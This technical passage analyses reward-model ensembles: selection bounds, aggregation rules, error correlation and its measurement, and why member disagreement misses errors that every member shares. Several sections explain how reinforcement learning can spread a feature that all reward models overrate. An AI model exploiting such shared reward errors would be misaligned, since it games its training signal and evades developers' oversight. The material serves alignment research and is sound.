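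The proof assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a number v such that the average of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2) for every λ. For a normal error with mean zero, v is simply the variance. The proof then has three steps:

1. For any positive λ, e^(λ · largest z) is one of the n terms e^(λz), so it is no larger than their sum, whose average is at most n·e^(λ²v/2).
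2. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/λ + λv/2.
3. This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n).

The expected overstatement is therefore at most √(2v log n) plus the offset. The offset raises every candidate's score equally, so it does not affect which one wins.

The table applies this to n = 64 and σ = 1. The last two columns give values instead of bounds, assuming that the candidates' true qualities and errors are all independent and normal and that quality has a variance of 1. The highest of 64 scores is then 2.34 standard deviations above the mean on average, and a fraction v/(1 + v) of that lead is error.

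| Ensemble | v | Bound on overstatement | Overstatement, normal case | Gain in true quality, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.04 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 2.14 |

An ensemble improves the accuracy of the winning score more than the quality of the chosen response. At ρ = 0.5, going from one member to five lowers the bound by 23% and the overstatement in the normal case by 33%, but raises the quality of the chosen response by only 12%. Even a perfect scorer would gain only 2.34.

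Afrin and Shihab saw a similar pattern with real reward models. They had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems, and scored them with five public reward models from three families. Compared with single models, the mean of all five cut the overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. It also raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so there were few correct answers to find, and a stronger language model could give different results.

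The preprint also shows that the expected regret, which is how much worse the chosen response is than the best of the n candidates, is at most 2√(2v log n). For one member and n = 64, this bound is 5.77, while the regret in the normal case is 0.69, so the bound is too loose to be very useful in practice.

### When the bound applies

The value of v can be much larger than the variance when large errors are rare. Suppose every member overstates one response in a thousand by 2 and scores the rest correctly. The variance of this error is only 0.004. If we use that as v, the formula gives 0.23 for n = 1,000. But 63% of prompts would have at least one overstated response among their 1,000 candidates, so the largest error averages about 1.26. The smallest v that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.29, over 70 times the variance. Knowing the variance of an ensemble's error is therefore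 not enough to guarantee the bound.

The candidates must also come from a fixed distribution, over which the errors average zero once the prompt's offset is removed, but they do not have to be independent. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that chooses each new candidate based on earlier scores, provided that the next error still averages zero, with the same v, given everything seen so far. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition.

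In simulations, the average stayed within the bound in all 120 settings, which combined one, two, four or eight members with five values of n from 2 to 32 and six values of ρ from 0 to 0.9. Each setting had 50,000 prompts, with normally distributed errors and qualities. Across the settings, the average largest error among the candidates was at most 78.7% of its bound, the average overstatement at most 55.7% and the average regret at most 11.6%.

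For one member and n = 32, the formula behind the normal-case columns gives the same maximum ratios as the simulation, to within rounding. This agreement confirms the algebra and the code, but, as Afrin and Shihab acknowledge, the simulation cannot show that real reward models have normal errors.

### Why cautious rules keep the shared error

The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty are meant to be safer than the mean, but neither removes an error that all members make equally. Suppose every member overstates a response by c, and member j also has its own error u_j. With q as the true quality, the combined scores are:

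- minimum: q + c + (smallest u_j)
- mean minus standard deviation: q + c + (mean of the u_j) − (standard deviation of the u_j)

Adding a shared error c to every reward model's score raises the mean, median and minimum by c and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Even a heavy variance penalty therefore doesn't remove c. From the scores alone, c is indistinguishable from real quality.

These rules can even reduce member-specific error less than the mean does. Suppose five members have normal errors with equal variance and ρ = 0.5. The combined error has a variance of 0.60 under the mean, 0.64 under the median, 0.65 under the mean minus the standard deviation and 0.72 under the minimum. The minimum is noisier than the mean because it depends on one extreme score instead of an average of five. It also lowers every score by the same amount on average, which does not affect the choice of winner.

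Cautious rules can help when members disagree much more about some responses than others, as they did about the off-topic reply in the first section. Marking such responses down avoids errors that the mean would only reduce. This may be why the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty slightly outperformed the mean for the smaller T5 reward models on TL;DR, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that high variance was a bigger problem. Overall, they found the minimum inferior to the other rules.

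The choice of rule hardly mattered in Afrin and Shihab's maths test. With all five members and n = 32, the mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each did so on 13, a difference well within chance.

### Shared random error and systematic bias

The theory of ensembles has dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved an exact identity for the squared error on any single input:

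squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − ambiguity,

where the ambiguity is the average squared distance of the members' outputs from their mean. The mean's squared error is therefore never greater than the members' average, and the gain equals the amount of disagreement.

Averaging helps far more on one of the two bad replies in the first section than on the other. Both had a true quality of 0. For the off-topic reply, the members' average squared error is 1.278 and the ambiguity is 1.028, so averaging removes 80% of the error. For the long-winded reply, the figures are 2.254 and 0.004, so averaging removes 0.2%. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a strongly biased ensemble generally has little ambiguity, because its networks have learned very similar functions.

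Their identity describes one set of trained networks. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, asked how large the error would be on average if the whole ensemble were trained again and again. In the form given by Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, the answer has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/J + (1 − 1/J) × covariance.

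Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Variance is how much one member's output changes from run to run, and covariance is how much two members' outputs change together. If bias is zero, this is the same formula as before, with covariance equal to ρσ². Brown and colleagues point out that an equivalent formula appeared in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, where spreading money across many shares cannot remove the risk they have in common.

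Errors shared by reward models can contribute to either covariance or bias. A quirk of one pretraining run affects every member of an ensemble fine-tuned from it, but another pretraining seed would have produced a different quirk, so this shared random error adds to the covariance. An error that appears whichever seed is used, such as favouring lists because the labels favour them, is a systematic bias.

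Suppose that on some response the bias is 1, each member's variance is 1, and the covariance is 0.5 for members with the same base and 0 for members with different ones. The expected squared error is then:

| Ensemble | Bias² | Variance/J | Covariance part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Five members, one base | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited members, one base | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
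| Five members, five bases | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited members, all different bases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Using different bases removes the covariance, but the bias remains no matter how many bases are used. Only members with biases in opposite directions can reduce it, because the formula averages the members' biases before squaring. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) therefore recommends calling this term the bias of the ensemble.

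The error correlation ρ is measured across responses, not across training runs, so it cannot be used to determine whether a shared error comes from the pretraining run or the labels. A tendency to overrate lists raises ρ in the same way in either case. A developer who measures a ρ of 0.5 can therefore work out how much averaging the current members can help, but not how much a new set of base models would help.

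### Why reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n

Best-of-n can make any response at most n times more likely than it was under the original policy, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a search very close to the original policy.

This matters most for rare systematic errors. In the earlier example, every member overstates one response in a thousand by 2. If the feature responsible also lowers true quality by 1, each such response scores 1 higher than it would without the feature. With best-of-64, at most 6.2% of the returned responses can have the feature, because only 6.2% of prompts have such a response among their 64 candidates.

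Reinforcement learning can spread the feature to almost every response. With the KL penalty coefficient from the T5 Helpfulness run, β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(1/0.05), or about 485 million. If the feature starts in one of every thousand responses, making it nearly universal adds about 0.35 in KL penalty and raises the ensemble's score by 1, while true quality falls by 1.

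If only one of five members made this mistake, the mean score would be too high by 0.4 instead of 2. The feature would then lower the score by 0.6, and the policy would learn to avoid it. Averaging can therefore prevent a hack that exploits one member's error, even though it removes only part of that error.

The selection bound does not cover this kind of training because it assumes that errors average zero over the candidates. Once most responses have the feature, their average error is close to 2. On the original policy's responses, the same mistake contributed only 0.004 to the variance, so a developer who measured ρ and σ² before training could easily have missed it.

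In the T5 experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n did, and that the larger T5 evaluator's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models, but also in many cases with finetune ensembles. It happened least with pretrain ensembles, and only when their members were T5-base models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move to regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

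However, greater distance from the starting policy does not always mean more damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

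## Can disagreement between members reveal a shared mistake?

Unlike a single reward model, an ensemble produces a spread of scores for each response. Many researchers read a wide spread as a sign that the training data don't settle how good the response is. A narrow spread doesn't show that a score is safe to optimise, because a mistake that every member makes does not widen the spread.

### How researchers use disagreement

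Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, as when raters split evenly between two good summaries, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Researchers use the spread between members to estimate the epistemic kind, because models that fit the same comparisons tend to differ where those comparisons leave room. *RewardUQ* lists several uses for such estimates:

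- Developers subtract a multiple of the spread from the score, so that the policy avoids responses on which members disagree.
- They leave responses with a wide spread out of the policy's training.
- They ask raters to label the comparisons on which members disagree most, since those labels should change the ensemble most. This is a form of active learning.

All of these uses assume that the spread is wider where the scores are wrong.

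### Why a shared error doesn't show

Disagreement here means Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity, which is the members' average squared distance from their mean. Like the standard deviation, it stays the same when every member makes the same error.

Among the three replies in the first section, the members' standard deviation was 1.01 for the off-topic reply and 0.06 for both the long-winded reply and the sound one. A developer who discards every reply with a standard deviation above 0.5 removes the off-topic reply but then returns the long-winded one. A developer who asks raters about the reply with the widest spread learns that the off-topic reply is bad, but the raters never see the long-winded one.

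A cleverer statistic would not help. In Afrin and Shihab's model, a member's score is q + b + e (true quality, prompt offset and error on the response). Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Replace q with q + h, and replace every member's e with e − h. Each score becomes

(q + h) + b + (e − h) = q + b + e,

which is what it was before. (The zero average only keeps the errors centred. A constant shift would go into the offset and would not change which response wins.)

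In the table, h is −0.5 for the sound and off-topic replies and +1 for the long-winded one.

| Reply | Mean score | Standard deviation | True quality, case 1 | True quality, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Long-winded answer | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The ensemble picks a worthless reply in case 1 and the best reply in case 2, where users wanted a thorough answer. Each member's scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic a developer computes from them is the same too. Adding members doesn't help, because h cancels in each new member's score as well.

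Telling the two cases apart requires either outside evidence about quality, which the next section covers, or an assumption about the structure of the errors. Zhao and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption in a method called CARE, which models the scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden shared influences. In Afrin and Shihab's maths test, CARE selected a correct answer on 11 of 120 problems, and the plain mean did so on 12. This result isn't evidence for or against the approach in general.

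### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement can also be high when the ensemble works well. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, split between a part all members share and a part specific to each. Afrin and Shihab's formulas give these averages for five members.

| Shared variance | Member-specific variance | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
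| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity requires. Among ensembles with equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree most has the most accurate average prediction.

A developer with one ensemble wants to know whether disagreement identifies the responses that this ensemble gets wrong. In the simplest model it doesn't, even for member-specific errors. If those errors are normally distributed with the same variance on every response, their mean and spread are statistically independent, so a response on which the members happen to disagree is no more likely to have a wrong mean score than any other.

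Disagreement between members is informative when some kinds of response really do produce a wider spread of scores than others. It could even point to shared errors, if shared and individual errors grow together on unfamiliar text. The identification result doesn't rule this out, but it means the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it, so someone has to check them against known answers.

### An early test with reward models

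Gleave and Irving ran such a check in 2022 with the resampled ensemble described earlier. Their main base model had 417 million parameters. They knew that Paul Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method in 2017 to choose which clips of simulated robots and Atari games people should compare, and that it had helped on about three quarters of the tasks.

In the labelling experiment, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from the TL;DR data, revealed the label of one, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. Another picked a member at random and followed its preferences, and a third chose the comparison about which a single model was least certain. Over five seeds, none did significantly better than choosing at random.

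This may be partly because a model of this size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the labellers only about 62% of the time, so even a perfect choice of 4,096 comparisons might not have raised accuracy much.

The other experiment tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle in place of the raters. The ensemble learned from labels sampled from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so the researchers knew the correct probability for every comparison. They then computed the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error. It ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42 members. Even the highest correlation corresponds to only 13% of the variance. These tests covered base models from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

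Gleave and Irving extrapolate from this rise and suggest that thousands of members might be enough. I expect the gains to run out sooner. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from three members has a relative standard error of 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members. Most of the sampling noise is therefore gone by 42 members, yet disagreement is still only weakly linked to error.

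The oracle test also makes the ensemble look better than it is, because anything the oracle learned from the labels counts as correct. If the oracle and every member had learned to reward copied passages because raters liked them, the test would have recorded no error.

Gleave and Irving blamed the shared base model and suggested training several smaller ones instead. They did not try it, so the explanation is still a conjecture. The T5 experiment later showed that reward models from separate pretraining runs disagree more. The extra disagreement helps identify errors only if it occurs on responses that the ensemble gets wrong.

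### Distance from the training data

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and three of them use the spread among several scores. The scores come from 20 small scoring networks trained on top of one frozen language model, from eight lightweight adapters trained on one base, or from one model with parts of its final embedding randomly switched off 20 times.

The fourth method needs no ensemble. It trains a single linear head on a frozen model's embedding z and computes the uncertainty as

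u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how uncertain the head's weights are before training. The value of u is small if training pairs often differed in the direction of z and large if they never did. In effect, u measures how far a response is from what the preference data covered, as the base model represents it.

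This can expose a mistake that members agree on. In the earlier two-feature example, quality and list format always rose together in the training pairs. Members with nearly equal starting weights all gave a worthless list a score of about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With 1,000 such pairs and λ = 1, the distance method gives these values:

| Response | Quality | List format | Score | u |
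|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer in list format | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Good plain answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Worthless list | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

The worthless list now stands out. To rank it below the good plain answer, a developer has to subtract at least 1.4 times u from each score.

However, the size of u depends on λ, which the data do not determine. An ensemble whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1 would also give about 3.5 for the worthless list. In this linear example, the distance method and the ensemble differ only in how much variation they assume where the data provide no information.

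Distance also misses errors that come from the labels. If we add 1,000 pairs that differ only in list format, and raters choose the list 53% of the time, u for the worthless list falls to 0.16, but the reward model still overrates the list by 0.6. More pairs of the same kind would shrink u further without reducing the error. A large u can reveal a gap in the preference data, but a small u doesn't show whether the raters were right.

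*RewardUQ* tests all four methods on RewardBench, where each comparison has a known better answer. It gives every response a range of plausible scores and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. Methods rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. The distance method scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, and the paper recommends no single method. Both methods did much better when built on a Skywork reward model than on a general-purpose Qwen3 model.

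*RewardUQ* is a fair test of whether uncertainty flags mistakes on ordinary benchmark comparisons. But it deliberately leaves out policy training, so it does not show how well any of the four methods performs once a policy has moved towards high-scoring responses.

### Tests with a policy

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained policies in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. For each response, their reward model outputs a score and a variance, which estimates how much human judgements of the response would vary. They also built an ensemble of three such models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama base, using different seeds, and measured uncertainty by the largest gap between two members' scores.

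The gap was much larger on invented multiplication problems than on samples from the training data. Lou and colleagues give three of these problems in their appendix, including 21343 × 39414, all with correct answers. The members therefore diverged because the input was unfamiliar, and this result doesn't show that they diverge over bad answers. In a more useful check on 2,000 held-out prompts, the scores became more accurate when the researchers dropped responses with a wide gap.

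The policy gains came from the single model's predicted variance, not from the spread between members. One experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A reward model created the pairs from the policy's own outputs, and Lou and colleagues kept the half with the lower variance. The resulting policy outperformed one trained with a reward model matched to the starting policy, while training on all the pairs gave much worse results. In a PPO experiment, the policy beat its starting version 60.2% of the time without an uncertainty penalty, and more often when responses above a variance threshold lost reward. GPT-4 judged both experiments, so any bias it shares with the reward model would have counted as an improvement.

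In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty in two ways, by the spread among members and by the distance of responses from the preference data. They optimised three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against the mean of three reward models built on one 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, constraining each version to stay near its starting point with a different strength. With a tighter constraint, the members disagreed more (1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 on average, from loosest to tightest) but the responses lay closer to the preference data, so the policies ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

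Sahoo and colleagues also report that reward hacking rose with disagreement, but this is weak evidence. Three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot support their claim of significance at the 5% level. They measure hacking as the proxy reward minus the true reward, each relative to its starting value. This difference was negative for most of training, which they interpret as the proxy overstating quality, but their definition implies the opposite.

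| Work | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Use with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Members' spread | None |
| *RewardUQ* | Spread in three methods, distance in one | None |
| Lou and colleagues | Members' spread | Best-of-n, but chosen by score |
| Lou and colleagues | One model's predicted variance | Filtering and penalties, with gains |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Members' spread and distance | Measured during training, not used to steer it |
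| Coste and colleagues | Members' spread | Penalty, with less overoptimisation |

The last row is the best evidence that disagreement between members can help a policy. Coste and colleagues penalised disagreement during optimisation, and Afrin and Shihab report that cautious rules of this kind substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small pilot that used disagreement to choose the training data for a DPO policy. It showed no benefit, but with only three seeds it could not rule out a useful one.

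### What disagreement still catches

Coste and colleagues' gains do not contradict the identification result. A disagreement penalty works against a response that only one or two members overrate, such as the off-topic reply, and Afrin and Shihab agree that disagreement has uses of this kind. It can identify ambiguous prompts, regions where a member's scores are badly calibrated, and comparisons where another label would probably change which response the ensemble prefers. In many settings, preventing hacks that exploit a single member is reason enough to use a penalty.

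As the penalty steers the policy away from responses that divide the members, the responses left to exploit are increasingly those that every member scores too high. The same low level of disagreement is therefore weaker evidence that the scores are accurate late in training than it is at the start.

If a developer sends raters only the responses on which an ensemble's members disagree, the ensemble's most confident mistakes never get labelled. Spending part of the labelling budget on responses that score highly with little disagreement would give raters a chance to find them.

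## How is error correlation between reward models measured?

The gain from averaging reward models depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, so a developer needs to measure ρ before deciding whether to train more of them. How often the models agree is a poor substitute, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models that err independently. If each is right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% if each is right 50% of the time.

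### Five measures on twenty prompts

Suppose three reward models, A, B and C, score the same four responses to each of 20 prompts, and experts have picked the best response to each prompt. A model is right about a prompt if it gives that response its highest score. In the invented results below, x and y stand for two different bad responses.

| Prompts | Choice of A | Choice of B | Choice of C |
|---|---|---|---|
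| 1–10 | Best | Best | Best |
| 11 | x | x | x |
| 12 | Best | x | x |
| 13–14 | Best | x | y |
| 15 | x | Best | y |
| 16–18 | Best | Best | x |
| 19–20 | x | Best | Best |

A and B each make four mistakes, and C makes eight. Researchers use several measures to compare two such models:

- Raw agreement is the share of prompts on which they choose the same response.
- Agreement when both are wrong is the share of their joint mistakes on which they choose the same bad response.
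- The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation between their error indicators, which are 1 where a model is wrong and 0 where it is right. If the models are wrong on shares p and q of the prompts, and both are wrong on a share s, then φ = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).
- Error consistency starts from c_obs, the share of prompts on which both are right or both are wrong. Independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The measure is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).
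- Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced, uses the same fraction but counts two different wrong choices as a disagreement. With m responses per prompt, c_exp becomes a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

| Measure | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
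| φ | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Error consistency | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| CAPA | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

A and B agree exactly as often as B and C do, but the errors of A and B are almost unrelated, while C makes every mistake that B makes. Raw agreement doesn't show this difference because C's extra mistakes lower its agreement with B. Those extra mistakes also limit φ for B and C to 0.61, the highest value possible for two models with these error rates.

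*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses this measure for multiple-choice tests, where overall agreement would mostly reflect accuracy. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so A and B score 100% on the basis of a single prompt. It is useless for ordinary preference data, because two models that are both wrong about a pair must have chosen the same response.

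With only two responses, CAPA also reduces to error consistency if it uses the models' choices. It can instead use their probabilities, which distinguish a confident choice from a near tie, but this can understate how correlated reward models' errors are. Suppose two identical reward models give the better response a Bradley-Terry probability of 73% on four fifths of the pairs and 27% on the rest. They make the same mistakes, so their CAPA is 1 when computed from their choices, but it is only 0.15 when computed from these probabilities.

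φ is the measure that fits the formula for the effective number of members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the average φ for this purpose in a study of language model judges. In the invented example the average is 0.26, so the three models are worth about two independent ones.

### Measures for continuous scores

Recording only whether each choice is right or wrong discards most of a reward model's output. Spearman's rank correlation uses the order of all n responses. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's ranks under the two models. If two models rank five responses identically except that they swap first with second place and fourth with fifth, the correlation is 0.8. The models still choose different winners, so agreement on the best-of-n winner is also worth reporting. The agreement rate expected by chance is 1/n.

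Both measures mix shared error with shared knowledge of quality, and the identification result in the previous section implies that the scores alone cannot separate the two.

Separating the reward models' errors from true quality requires an outside estimate of that quality, called an anchor. The developer puts the models' scores and the anchor on one scale, subtracts the anchor's value from each score, and centres the differences within each prompt. The average product of two models' differences is the covariance of their errors. The error correlation, ρ, is the average covariance between different models divided by the average variance. Kim and colleagues used a similar method on ratings of how well CVs matched job advertisements, correlating the differences between each model's ratings and a human's.

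### How the anchor changes the result

Let the anchor equal true quality plus an error η with variance τ², and let e_j be member j's true error. The measured covariance between members j and k is then

Cov(e_j, e_k) − Cov(e_j, η) − Cov(e_k, η) + τ².

An anchor that makes the same mistakes as the members lowers the measured covariance, and unrelated noise in the anchor raises it. The table shows both effects for five members whose errors have a variance of 1 and a true ρ of 0.5.

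| Anchor | Measured variance | Measured covariance | Measured ρ | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Makes the shared error at half strength | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.78 |
| Makes the shared error at full strength | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Independent noise, τ² = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.36 |

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 model as an evaluator, but it may have shared the ensemble members' errors because it learned from the same preference data. Its accuracy on held-out TL;DR comparisons was 79.5%, against 71.4% for the largest members, but this does not rule out shared errors, because held-out comparisons with the same bias as the training data cannot reveal them.

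PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, detected more reward hacking. To keep the order of the responses from influencing its choice, Eisenstein and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and took a majority vote over eight samples per order.

A judge can also share errors with a model without having learned from the same preference data. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without giving them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

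Anchor noise η is easy to mistake for shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that when η is independent of the members' errors, it adds its variance τ² to every entry of the error covariance matrix, including the entries between different members. Members with independent errors would therefore appear correlated, with a measured ρ of 0.33 when τ² is 0.5. Disagreement between members does not change, because η cancels when one member's error is subtracted from another's.

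### Using two anchors

The noise can be removed with two anchors. Compute member j's error against one anchor and member k's error against the other. If the anchors' errors are η₁ and η₂, the covariance of the two results is

Cov(e_j, e_k) − Cov(e_j, η₂) − Cov(η₁, e_k) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

There is no τ² term because neither anchor is multiplied by itself. The remaining unwanted terms vanish if the anchors' errors are unrelated to the members' errors and to each other. Afrin and Shihab also require both anchors' errors to average zero within each prompt.

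In a test of the correction on 200,000 simulated errors, the true variance of the ensemble mean was 0.625. As τ² rose from 0 to 1, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. The simulated anchors were independent by construction, which is hard to achieve in practice. If both anchors overrate long answers, Cov(η₁, η₂) is positive and the correction leaves part of the false correlation in place. If the ensemble members also overrate long answers, the correction hides real shared error, just as a single anchor would.

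Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, for example when one is a program that checks answers and the other is a held-out judge. An exact checker has no error, so it needs no second anchor. The correction therefore matters mainly for tasks that have no exact checker.

Good anchors are also hardest to find on these tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, held-out reward models built on Llama and Mistral. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on grade-school maths problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both anchors measured quality plus unrelated errors, their rankings could correlate negatively only through sampling noise. So at least one condition for the correction seems to have failed on the open-ended prompts.

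### A valid but uninformative guarantee

Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a certificate, a limit on the error of the selected response that holds with a stated probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two responses to each of m prompts. For each anchor, take the difference between the ensemble's errors on the two responses, which cancels the prompt's offset.
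2. Multiply the differences from the two anchors, and halve the average product over all prompts. This estimates the variance of the ensemble's error.
3. Add an allowance for having only m prompts, C₁C₂√(log(1/δ)/2m), where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences and δ is the accepted chance of failure.
4. Convert this upper limit on the variance into a limit on the largest error among n candidates.

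They applied it to 80 maths problems, using an exact answer check and a Llama-based reward model as the two anchors. Scores ran from 0 to 1, so C₁ and C₂ were both 2. With δ at 0.025, the allowance was 0.61, about 36 times the median variance estimate of 0.017. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, aggregation rule and n, the certificate gave upper bounds of 2 on the centred error and 1 on the regret. These bounds always held, but they were uninformative because they follow from the scale alone.

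Afrin and Shihab calculate that it would take about 100,000 prompts to shrink the allowance to the size of the estimate. Even then, the certificate would not be useful at n = 32, because their formula with a known variance of 0.017 gives an error limit of 5.3, or 2.9 in their tighter version, and both exceed the trivial limit of 2. As an earlier example showed, a small variance cannot rule out rare large errors, however precisely a developer measures it.

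### Pairwise correlation and joint failure

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all members of an ensemble fail together. Suppose three reward models judge 100 preference pairs. Each is wrong on 20 pairs, and any two of them are both wrong on 10, so φ is 0.375 for every two models. All three could be wrong together on as many as 10 pairs or on none.

| Models that are wrong | Pairs, pattern 1 | Pairs, pattern 2 |
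|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 |

The effective number of members is 1.71 in both patterns. In pattern 1, the models never all fail on the same pair, but a majority vote is wrong on 30 pairs, which is worse than a single model. In pattern 2, a majority vote is wrong on only 10 pairs, but every model is wrong on those 10.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any rule that returns one of the members' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. For reward models judging two responses, this limit also applies to the mean, median and minimum of their scores, since all three favour the worse response whenever every member does. With more responses, an ensemble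 can exceed the limit. If three members each rank a different bad response first and the same good one second, the mean can still select the good one.

Chen tested 67 language models on 330 competition maths problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. This gives an estimate of 5.2% for β, the share of problems that all the models fail (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard method for predicting β assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and fails when the score is below a threshold. When fitted to the pairwise data, this method predicted 2.1%. There was no gap between the predicted and observed values for two models, but the gap grew steadily as Chen added more.

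Chen attributes the gap to questions that all the models get wrong. If all the models get the same 5% of questions wrong and err independently on the rest, and each has a total error rate of 20%, φ is only 0.21, but β cannot fall below 5%.

The prediction requires the correlation between the hidden scores, which was 0.78 for Chen's models. Mistakenly using φ, which was 0.53, gives a β of 0.16% and makes the gap look 32-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

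Pairwise correlation can sometimes predict joint failures closely. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all right on 290, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. A beta distribution of item difficulty, fitted using only the judges' average error rate and average φ, predicts 47 and 288. Kohli does not report this calculation, and the pairwise data can't show in advance whether the beta assumption will hold. Counting joint failures directly is safer but takes many labelled prompts. Chen's count rests on 17 problems, and finding no joint failures in 130 questions would still allow a rate of almost 3%.

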